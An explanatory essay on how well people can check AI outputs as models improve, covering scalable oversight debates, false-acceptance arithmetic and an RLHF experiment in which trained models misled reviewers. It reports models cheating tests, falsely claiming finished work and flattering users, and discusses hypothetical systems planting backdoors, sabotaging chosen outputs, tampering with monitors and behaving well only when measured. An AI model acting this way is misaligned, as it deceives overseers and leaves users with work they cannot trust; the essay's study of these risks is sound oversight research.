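# Human Checking of AI Outputs as AI Improves, and Expert Disagreement About Machine Claims

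## What checking an AI's output involves

Checking an AI system's output means judging whether it is right, such as whether a proof establishes its theorem, whether a program does what its user wanted, or whether a patient has the diagnosed disease. The checker can be a person, a panel, a program or another AI system. AI companies rely on checkers to train their models and to decide when a model is ready for release. Anyone who acts on an AI system's answer also relies on some check, even if only a glance. For about ten years, researchers have worried that these checks will become less reliable as AI systems become better at their tasks than the people who check them.

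### Ways to check a code change

Suppose an AI system has rewritten four thousand lines of the software that schedules operations in a hospital, and an engineer must decide whether to install the new version.

She could redo the work herself and compare the two versions. That takes all the skill and most of the time she hoped to save, but it is sometimes useful. Jan Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) considers code that a reviewer cannot safely run because it might hide something malicious. Leike, who has worked on the supervision of AI at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, suggests that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

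More often she would follow the reasoning by reading the change line by line and asking whether each step does what it should. Referees read proofs in the same way. Reading seems easier than writing, but it only works for someone who would recognise a bad step. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks, which take less effort than the work they check, from unbounded checks, which require full competence in the subject. Putting a proposed solution back into its equation is a bounded check. The paper's example of an unbounded check is validating a proof.

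Or she could test consequences. This works well for software, because she can run the new version on last month's operating lists and see whether two surgeons end up in one theatre. A doctor might similarly order a blood test that should come back positive if the diagnosis is right. But a test covers only the cases that somebody thought of, and a system can pass a test without doing the job. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's figures showing that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that had no honest solution.

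She could also install the change and wait for the outcome. This is the most convincing check, but for much work it is also the least usable. Leike (2024), in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of asking whether an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, harmed anyone during a long task. No one wants to find out by letting the agent run. A proof has almost no outcome to wait for, unless later work that relies on it turns out to be wrong.

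The remaining option is to trust a source. The engineer might approve the change because a senior colleague has read it, because the system's last fifty changes caused no problems, or because the system reports that every test passed. This takes almost no effort, but the engineer is then judging the source rather than the change. The system's own report can be unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples.

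Some outputs are hard to check with any of these methods. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that must determine from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. Redoing that work takes a team of lawyers. The reasoning draws on all the records, no experiment can test it, and a court's verdict may come years later, if at all.

### Where checks enter an AI system's life

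The engineer checks a system that is already in use, but people also check outputs during training, when their verdicts help shape the system. Training on human feedback adjusts a model so that it produces outputs people rate highly. *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version, which OpenAI developed with DeepMind. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated figure and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. A program fitted a reward function, a rule that scores each behaviour, to those choices. A learning algorithm then adjusted the figure's movements to raise the score, and the program showed the person more pairs, selecting those whose ranking was least certain. The figure learned to backflip from around 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

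The same report describes a failure that people in the field still bring up. A robot being trained to grasp objects placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators approved because they could not judge depth well from the video. Nothing in the training distinguished a real grasp from an apparent one, because the score came entirely from what the evaluators believed they saw. OpenAI fixed this case by adding lines to the picture that helped evaluators see depth, without changing the learning algorithm.

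A checker's error can therefore be trained into the model, where it does more damage than an undeserved good review. Bowkis and colleagues describe how this happens on tasks that people judge badly. If reviewers catch arithmetic slips but overlook unjustified assumptions, training on their ratings makes the slips rarer but does nothing about the assumptions, or even encourages them if they make an answer look neater. After enough training, most of the remaining errors are the sort these reviewers miss, and because they find little to object to, they may conclude that the model has become reliable. This can happen without any intention to deceive. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, attributes recent models' tendency to oversell their work mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. That explanation is a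 researcher's informed guess, not an experimental result.

Developers check a model again before release, and here too human approval can mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good. It began to withdraw the update three days later and called the release the wrong decision.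 The trial relied on users' approval, which the training had also rewarded, so it was poorly suited to exposing a fault that came from pleasing users.

Testing before release has a further limit when the system is an agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers build agents to handle tasks nobody has specified step by step, so no one can list all their possible sequences of actions in advance. The paper adds that testing long sequences takes far more resources than testing single answers, and that people who review only the finished output miss errors. It concludes that people have to supervise agents while the agents work.

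### Terms for describing the problem

The capability gap is the difference in skill, on a given task, between the system that produced an output and the checker. It depends on the checker as well as the system, so a consultant and a first-year medical student who read the same AI diagnosis face different gaps. AI systems improve partly through scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and more training. A developer might, for instance, train a model's successor with ten times the computation. If the system's skill grows and the checker's does not, the gap widens.

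Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the judgement being tested. A biopsy, for example, can supply it for a cancer diagnosis. Without ground truth, no one can count a checker's mistakes, which makes research on checking awkward, as Leike (2023) explained in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Researchers want test tasks that are real, too hard for people to judge unaided, and have known answers, but real tasks that people cannot judge usually have no known answer. Researchers can instead take an answer of unknown quality, insert a flaw, and test whether evaluators given either the original or the altered version can find it. The inserted flaws may not resemble those that AI systems produce by themselves. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two other stand-ins: tasks that specialists can judge but laypeople cannot, and research questions that scientists settled after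 the model's training data ended. In each of these designs, somebody knows the answer, or at least where the flaw is, so applying the results to tasks where nobody does requires extrapolation.

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a checker passes as right. Suppose a system writes 200 code changes, of which 40 are faulty, and a reviewer passes all the sound changes and 10 of the faulty ones. Her false acceptance rate is 10 in 40, or 25%, although she judged 95% of the changes correctly. If a better system produces only 10 faulty changes in 200, but with subtler faults, and she passes 5 of them, her rate doubles to 50% even though the number of faulty changes she accepts falls from 10 to 5. So checking can become less reliable while the accepted work becomes better on average. How reassuring this is depends on how much harm the remaining faults can do.

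Some tasks allow such counting more than others. In November 2024, Leike introduced a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear success criteria that experts agree on, while fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, lack them. The boundary is not sharp, since the code for an experiment may run correctly and still reflect doubtful choices about what to measure.

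A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can recognise a photograph of a bus, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The troublesome cases are hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement of the output is systematically flawed, meaning that the errors lean the same way and adding more reviewers does not cancel them out. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate this with the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through. Physicists gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could correct the error because they could test their hypotheses. The paper is mainly concerned with verdicts that a new AI system is safe, and the decisive test of such a verdict might be a disaster caused by the system.

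### How the question arose

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named the problem scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (their abstract has "scalable supervision"). In their account, a person who looks for long enough can judge the work, but there isn't enough time to check everything this way. For example, a user could judge how well a robot had cleaned an office by inspecting it for a few hours, but training requires far too many judgments for that. Developers therefore rely on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can pass by hiding the mess. They suggested using the few thorough inspections to learn which quick checks can stand in for them, and when.

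*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) dropped that assumption and ranked tasks by what people can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others but can judge them, such as a robot's backflip. They cannot even judge still others, because the behaviour is too hard to understand or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. In the board game Go, for example, only someone roughly as strong as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can assess its moves. The paper proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. By 2022, when *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues) defined scalable oversight, the term meant supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both the cost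 of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate as difficulties.

In the 2023 talk, Leike argued that AI systems can take on harder tasks as AI progresses, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate "doesn't scale with AI progress". He expected training on human feedback to start failing once the systems' tasks became too hard for people to evaluate reliably. His example was an entire code base written by a language model, with bugs too subtle for its reviewers to find. The argument concerns people working without help, and Leike concluded that AI should assist them. It also gives no date for when the training would start to fail, which presumably happens earlier for some tasks than for others. In January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that researchers could still read and understand what their models produced, and that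 a good part of a year's work on hard fuzzy tasks had brought little progress.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had reported by October 2026 that AI was writing at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August, its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human checkers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. The checkers would then face the shortage of time that the 2016 paper described. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." In leading open-source AI projects,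 they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. Comments are an indirect measure of attention, since a careful reader may find nothing to remark on, but the finding is consistent with what the engineers report.

Discussions of oversight tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether outputs get harder to check, which means asking how false acceptance rates change as the capability gap grows. The second is what expert disagreement shows. Experts can agree and be wrong, as physicists were about the aether, and they can disagree about work that is easy to read because they hold it to different standards. The third is whether AI can do the checking, which the answers to the first two don't settle. Depending on how good it is, an AI checker might make an output usable that no person could judge alone, or it might accept errors that a person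 would have caught. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, treats human oversight as another stage of verification whose reliability has to be established. The reliability of an AI checker has to be established too, and this requires ground truth, which is scarcest on the tasks where people most need the help.

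## Whether checking stays easier than producing as AI improves

Leike expects AI systems to surpass their human reviewers, but he also thinks evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. These views are compatible because, if checking is easier, a person can supervise a system somewhat more skilled than she is. Researchers disagree about how large that skill gap can be. Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers behind the 2018 debate proposal, thinks it can be large. John Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), think human supervision will fail early and on the tasks that matter most.

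### Why checking looks easier

Puzzles give the clearest examples of checking being easier than producing. A sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver must try many candidates against the constraints, but a finished grid is trivial to check, as the AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Computer scientists call a problem like this NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Problems that a computer can also solve within such a limit are called P. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are right, many problems have solutions that are quick to check but, in the worst cases, slow to find.

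In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike starts from this belief and then gives everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and he argues that any sport worth watching must be like that. Shoppers compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. Employers judge their staff with a small fraction of the effort the staff put into their work. These judgements are rough, but a company that could not make them would promote and fire people at random. Christiano (2022) makes the broadest claim. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he appeals to practical experience in research and development, where he finds verification "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives little argument for this or most of the essay's other points.

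Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet he reports that when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees agreed on whether to accept or reject them 77% of the time. They agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated good enough for a talk or a spotlight.

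The 77% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both might like the same fashionable mistake. Leike says only that the principle seems to hold for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

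Leike also grants exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Buyers of food supplements would need laboratory equipment to find out whether a pill contains what its label lists, so many poor products are sold. Leike also expects work designed to mislead to be harder to check than honest work. A malicious system could plant a backdoor, a hidden means of controlling a model, by choosing the random numbers used in the model's training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve the code. When a listener at his 2023 talk brought up counterexamples, Leike answered that what mattered was whether the principle fails for the work people are interested in. He claimed that it holds for academic research, including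 alignment research.

### A result that anyone could rerun

In October 2026 an AI system answered a question that had puzzled cryptographers for years, and an outsider confirmed the answer within two days. The question concerned a set of elliptic curves, equations used to build digital signatures, that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2000. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who offered a bounty for the answer in 2023, pointed out that these curves secure much of the web.

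Each curve depends on a twenty-byte seed. A standard procedure scrambles the seed with a hash function, whose output nobody can control, and uses the result to set part of the equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. This raised the suspicion that someone who secretly knew how to break a small fraction of curves could have tried seeds until one produced a breakable curve. The suspicion had some basis because, as Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, the NSA had put a backdoor in another product, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

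Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) retells the best explanation people had for the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves, which was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a joke phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Human searchers followed that explanation. Anthropic's model Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) describes the recipe in one paragraph. It starts the generator with the current time in seconds, draws bytes one at a time, tries each run of twenty as a seed, and discards those that yield an invalid curve. Valsorda wrote his own program to follow the recipe, confirmed the claim and paid the bounty.

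A match like this is almost certainly not a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, while twenty bytes can take about 10^48 values. Even if every second yielded ten thousand candidate seeds, the chance of any of them matching a given published seed by accident would be less than one in 10^36. Valsorda only had to run the recipe and compare its output with the published seeds. He did not have to trust Claude, retrace how it found the answer, or be as good at the search.

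Few tasks are this easy to check, because the published seeds served as ground truth and the claim was an exact statement about a short list of numbers. Rerunning a random number generator could not establish that the curves have no weakness, since that claim would cover every attack anyone might devise. Valsorda also reports that the known rules leave roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and that nobody has found a good explanation for the missing half. Still, the result makes a planted weakness much less plausible, and Valsorda writes that it reinforces confidence in the curves.

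### Flaws that buyers never notice

Puzzles are weak evidence about work in general, because NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The belief that P and NP differ is the belief that where checking is easy, it is often easier than solving. For some other problems, checking is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. A manager can work around this by sending back any program whose behaviour is unclear and asking for a plainer one, but this fails when bad work looks fine.

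Wentworth thinks bad work usually looks fine. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Because he hadn't noticed the flaw, it didn't affect his decision to buy, and the manufacturer had no reason to remove it. An office chair, for example, might feel comfortable in the shop but later give its owner a stiff neck that she blames on stress. Wentworth expects that people who hand alignment research to AI systems will likewise get work that is bad in ways they don't know to look for.

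A reader objected in a comment on the essay that when he learns more about popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he had not appreciated. Neither man has counted how often each happens, and Wentworth's side of the exchange concedes that the claim is testable but that testing it would take deep research into many different goods. More fundamentally, Wentworth's example is evidence against the claim that checking is good enough, but not against the claim Leike and Christiano explicitly make, that checking is easier than producing. Someone who cannot spot what is wrong with her refrigerator certainly could not have built a better one, so checking is still far easier for her than producing, even though she does it poorly.

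The discussion under Wentworth's essay contains harder cases. Suppose an AI system gives you a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for you. You could check every step and still not know whether its assumptions about what you value are right, because you don't understand your own values well enough to say. In another case, a company has a hundred workers on an expensive product that it can launch only once, and the product fails if any one of them makes a mistake. If it does fail, the worker who built the backup yellow connector cannot tell whether he did his job properly, and finding out which part broke would be a large project in itself. Even seeing the outcome, usually the most convincing check, does not show whether a particular piece of work was sound.

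Another case is a medical paper about how a protein affects inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for clumsy fraud or abused statistics, but can't tell from the paper alone whether the result is true. The last case is a large piece of software from an outside contractor. Some programs can prove that code meets a formal description of what it should do, but writing that description takes at least as much work as writing the code, and a security specialist would still distrust the assumptions behind it.

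Hiring an expert does not always solve the problem, because a buyer who cannot judge the work often cannot judge the expert. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth supposes that somebody alive knows how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years. Jeff Bezos has the money, but he cannot tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know, many of them sincerely. Smallpox offers a historical example in which we now know the right answer. Louis XV of France died of the disease in May 1774. That same year in England, the farmer Benjamin Jesty protected his family by infecting them with cowpox, a milder disease. If the king had offered a fortune for protection, many healers would have come forward, and his own physicians would probably have warned him against Jesty.

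Outcomes could eventually have shown which of these people were right. A trial can show whether a cancer drug works, and exposure to smallpox would have shown whether Jesty's method worked. But the rich man has no way to choose before paying for thousands of trials. So the argument is strongest where someone must judge a piece of work before acting on it, and where trying all the candidates would be too expensive or too harmful. It has little force against a claim like the one about the seeds, which a sceptic could test with an afternoon's programming.

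### Plans nobody could check in advance

In *AGI Ruin* (revised 2025), Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim about a narrower kind of output. He holds that people could not check the safety of any AI output that would enable a "pivotal act" before using it. A pivotal act is his term for an action decisive enough to stop anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world.

Yudkowsky reasons that if people could already carry out the act, they would not need the AI. So the AI's plan must rest on something it knows and they don't, at least that this series of steps leads to the result they want. They therefore can't work out everything the steps will do from their own knowledge. In his view, a system whose every action people can fully understand beforehand must be much weaker than they are in that field. He adds that nobody could give such a guarantee even about a hostile human of equal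 intelligence who was trying to fool them. He gives the example of people building an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. They could have the complete design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they have never heard of.

They could, however, switch it on and feel the air. The example counts against checking a machine by reading its design, but much less against checking it by its results. Checking by results can still miss a harm that nobody knows to look for. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic coolants. The refrigerators worked and nobody was poisoned. Chemists did not work out until 1974 that the gases would destroy the ozone layer, even though nobody had designed them to deceive.

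The argument does not show that people must work out all the effects of a plan before they know enough to accept it. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism they do not understand, and regulators license them on evidence from trials. Yudkowsky would answer that a pivotal act allows no trial, since a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. If so, the conclusion depends on there being a decisive act that people must approve all at once.

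Christiano first objects to the idea of a pivotal act, which he thinks is misguided. Trustworthy AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risks convincingly, without any single contribution being decisive. He expects systems to manage large technical projects by learning on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combining those skills. People would therefore see a long series of smaller results before anything like a world-changing plan, and could check many of them by trying them out.

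Christiano also doubts that a system able to do decisive research would be equally able to win reviewers over by persuasion. He writes that systems might become superhuman at research and persuasion at around the same time, and that either could easily come first, but that developers train them mainly for research. The point about training looks weaker after episodes like the GPT-4o update, in which a reward for users' approval helped make the model flatter them. Any system that people train on their own ratings practices pleasing them as well as doing the work.

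His remaining reply is that developers can search until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to another AI's proposals. The human then has to check the objections rather than find the flaws. Finding a security hole in a large program may take weeks, but someone who has found one can show where it is and use it to break in, which an ordinary engineer can confirm. An AI critic is much less help in showing that a program is sound, because when it stops finding holes, the engineer cannot tell whether there are none left or it has missed some.

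### Where the two sides differ

Christiano accepts that some outputs can't be checked, which is a larger concession than his "virtually every domain" suggests. In a footnote to the same essay, he lists obstacles that he takes seriously. A system might tamper with the instruments people use to monitor it, relying on facts so unfamiliar that people would not recognise the tampering even after studying the proposed action for a very long time. Some harmful actions would have no recognisable consequences for many years. Wentworth thinks there is a real chance of successfully handing most alignment work to AI, although he doesn't expect it to usually work, but he puts the chance that Christiano is basically right about checking at approximately zero.

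Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "easier". Christiano and Leike compare the effort of judging a piece of work with the effort of making it, while Wentworth and Yudkowsky ask whether the judgement is reliable enough to act on. Both sides can be right about the same task. A reviewer might need only a tenth of the author's time but miss half the flaws, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the flaws can do. In fraud investigation, a decent chance of catching each fraudster is useful because it deters others and the losses are bearable. The same chance is close to worthless if one undetected flaw would be fatal.

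Some properties are also easier to check than others. People tend to outsource work when they can easily check the result, such as whether a chair holds their weight or a program returns the right totals. Overall progress then depends on the part they can't check. Alignment research may divide in the same way. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* treats evaluation as a central difficulty and notes that some parts of the research seem easier to evaluate than others. An experiment that makes a model cheat less often on a given test is presumably easier to evaluate than an argument that no future model will cheat.

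How hard work is to check also depends on who produced it and why. Leike argues that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, human research would be in trouble too, since whoever found the solution could not convince anyone else to adopt it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who hopes that people will solve the problem unaided. But the mistakes in a human proposal are mostly honest, and readers rely on knowing that a colleague was trying to get it right. They don't have that assurance when the work comes from a system that developers selected for impressing reviewers.

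Some pessimists turn this into a counting argument. They argue that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page proposals that would persuade a good reviewer can also be correct, because correctness is a demanding extra condition. But the same reasoning would imply that people rarely write sound proposals, and they do so fairly often because they don't choose at random from everything persuasive. How likely a system's proposal is to be correct depends on how the system came to write it rather than another persuasive one, and the text may show little of that.

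The disagreement over deception seems the hardest of these to settle from past experience. Papers, phones and employees' work mostly come from people who are not trying to defeat the inspection, or who are no cleverer than the inspectors. The record supports Christiano for ordinary work by producers of ordinary skill, but less so when the producer is far more capable than the checker, and hardly at all when it is also trying to mislead.

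### How much accepted work is wrong

If a system makes mistakes but doesn't deceive its checkers, how serious it is when the checkers get worse depends as much on the system as on the checkers. Simple arithmetic helps to estimate this.

Let p be the share of a system's outputs that are correct. Let t be the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. Out of every batch, the checker accepts a fraction pt that is correct and a fraction (1 − p)f that is wrong. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore

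(1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f).

People who rely on a checker can be better off with a better model even if the checker misses a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a checker accepts 95% of its correct outputs and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, she accepts 475 correct ones and 100 wrong ones, so 17% of what she accepts is wrong. Now suppose a better model is right 90% of the time, but its remaining mistakes are subtle and she accepts 60% of them. If she still accepts 95% of correct outputs, she accepts 855 correct ones and 60 wrong ones. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls to 7%, even though her false acceptance rate has tripled.

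Encouraged by this, her employer gives the model harder tasks, on which it is again right only half the time. She still passes 60% of its mistakes. She accepts 475 correct outputs and 300 wrong ones, so 39% of the accepted work is wrong, more than twice the share at the start. The table also includes a case in which the model improves and the checker stays as good as she was.

| Case (t = 95% throughout) | Correct outputs (p) | False acceptance rate (f) | Wrong before the check | Wrong among accepted outputs |
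|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| Better model, check as good as before | 90% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Better model, subtler mistakes | 90% | 60% | 10% | 7% |
| Better model on harder tasks | 50% | 60% | 50% | 39% |

With the old model, the check reduced the share of wrong work from 50% to 17%. With the better model, it reduces the share from 10% to 7%, so nearly all of the safety now comes from the model. Someone who accepted all of the better model's outputs unread would have 10% wrong, compared with 17% for the careful checker using the old model. Accepted work can become safer even as the check contributes less, and a manager who watches only the rate of complaints would not notice the check's declining contribution.

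Among accepted outputs, the odds of error (the ratio of wrong to correct) equal the odds before the check, (1 − p)/p, multiplied by f/t. At f = 20%, the check divides the odds of error by almost five. At f = 60% it divides them by about 1.6, and at f = 95% it would do nothing, because the checker would pass good and bad work equally often. On the harder tasks, the model would have to be right 75% of the time for accepted work to be as safe as it was with the old model and the more accurate check. A better model makes accepted work safer on the tasks it has mastered, but that gain disappears when people move it to tasks it hasn't. Developers and customers have good reason to move it, since they want a better model for harder tasks.

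The formula is just arithmetic, so it holds for any batch of work if p, t and f are the true rates for that batch. People rarely know those rates. They measure f on other outputs, perhaps a set with planted mistakes, and assume it is the same for the new batch. The formula also treats every output as either right or wrong, which fits an arithmetic problem better than a legal opinion, and it counts a spelling mistake and a fatal dose as one error each.

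It also assumes that the system submits each piece of work once. If the old model, which is right half the time, always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half, one submission per task gives the 17% above. But if the system can revise and resubmit rejected work until it passes, and each new wrong version has its own 20% chance of being accepted, the checker will eventually accept a wrong answer on every task the model cannot do. Half of the accepted work is then wrong, even though the checker is no worse than before. Training a model on a checker's verdicts can have a similar effect, because it favours whatever mistakes the checker misses.

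Deception is a more serious problem for the calculation, because f is an average over the mistakes a system happens to make, and a deceptive system chooses its mistakes. If the better model turned ten of the correct answers among its 1,000 outputs into sabotage that the checker never spots, the share of accepted work that is wrong would rise from 6.6% to 7.6%. Nobody would notice that difference in a quality report, yet those ten outputs could do more damage than the other sixty accepted mistakes combined. Raising p hardly helps, since an otherwise perfect system could still sabotage ten outputs.

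A deceptive system might also behave well whenever people were measuring it. Yudkowsky argues that a system which understands its situation can choose what it shows people, including how capable it appears, so they cannot rely on its visible behaviour to reveal facts it has reason to hide. The values of p and f from a test would then describe only that test. A checker would need to know how often the best-disguised flaw the system can build would get past her, and she could estimate that only by having someone, or another AI system, try hard to build one.

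## How well people catch errors in AI work

Measuring a false acceptance rate takes a lot of work because researchers must already know which outputs are wrong. Companies usually record something easier to measure, such as how many code changes a person looked at and how many comments they left. These records show how closely people are looking, but not how many errors they miss.

### How approval selects hidden errors

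Language models learn from human feedback in rounds, much as the simulated figure learned its backflip. The model writes several answers to each question. A reward model, a program trained to imitate people's ratings, usually scores most of them. Training then makes the highly rated answers more likely in the next round.

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, 20% contain a blatant error and 20% contain a subtle one. Raters approve 95% of the right answers, 10% of the blatantly wrong ones and 90% of the subtly wrong ones. For simplicity, assume that each round multiplies each kind of answer's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

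| | Right | Blatant error | Subtle error | Raters approve | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 77% | 50% |
| After one round | 74% | 3% | 23% | 92% | 82% |
| After two rounds | 77% | 0.3% | 23% | 94% | 89% |

The model has improved, and blatant errors have almost disappeared. The raters' skill hasn't changed, but they now approve 89% of the wrong answers they see because the remaining errors are mostly subtle. Subtle errors remain because raters approve them almost as often as right answers, so training barely favors the right answers. If raters slightly preferred the subtly wrong answers, each round of training would make those answers more common relative to right ones.

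The example assumes that learning to avoid one kind of error doesn't affect the other. A real model might learn to avoid blatant errors by working more carefully, which would also remove some subtle ones. Or it might learn to disguise its blatant errors so that raters miss them, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which would happen.

### An experiment with reviewers against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), looked for the effect in people. In one task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other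 task, the model wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem. Ten students who had used the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

Both tasks had ground truth, because readers without a time limit had established the answers to the questions and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests. Wen and colleagues used models that were small even for 2024. For the passages, they trained one model on ratings of arguments about such questions and another on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program. Reviewers then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing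 which was which.

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. It did change how often people thought so.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
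| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed. In the worst case, reviewers choosing between two answers gave the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Reviewers still made an effort, using their full three minutes on the passages and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. The result for programs rests on ten students and is barely statistically significant.

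Reviewers' comments suggest why they missed the trained models' errors. The trained model invented evidence that fit its argument. The original model also invented evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant, and the model could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. In the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled code that reviewers struggled to read, so they relied on testing it. Its wrong programs could pass all the reviewers' tests, even when the original model's more readable attempt had passed more of the official tests.

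Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the software cut each passage off after about 480 tokens during training. They estimated using GPT-4o that this removed the information needed to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the passage and could score only how convincing an argument sounded, so the model being trained could learn to be persuasive but could hardly learn to be correct. When they reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

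They then repeated the general-preferences version with a newer model and gave the whole passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so the missing text explains much of the difference. The critique reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model was deliberately shown only part of the passage, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole passage either.

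The critique weakens the inference that ordinary training would produce such misleading answers, but it doesn't change how many wrong answers the reviewers approved. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that training on users' feedback has had this effect in real products. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgements and give the model what it needs to answer.

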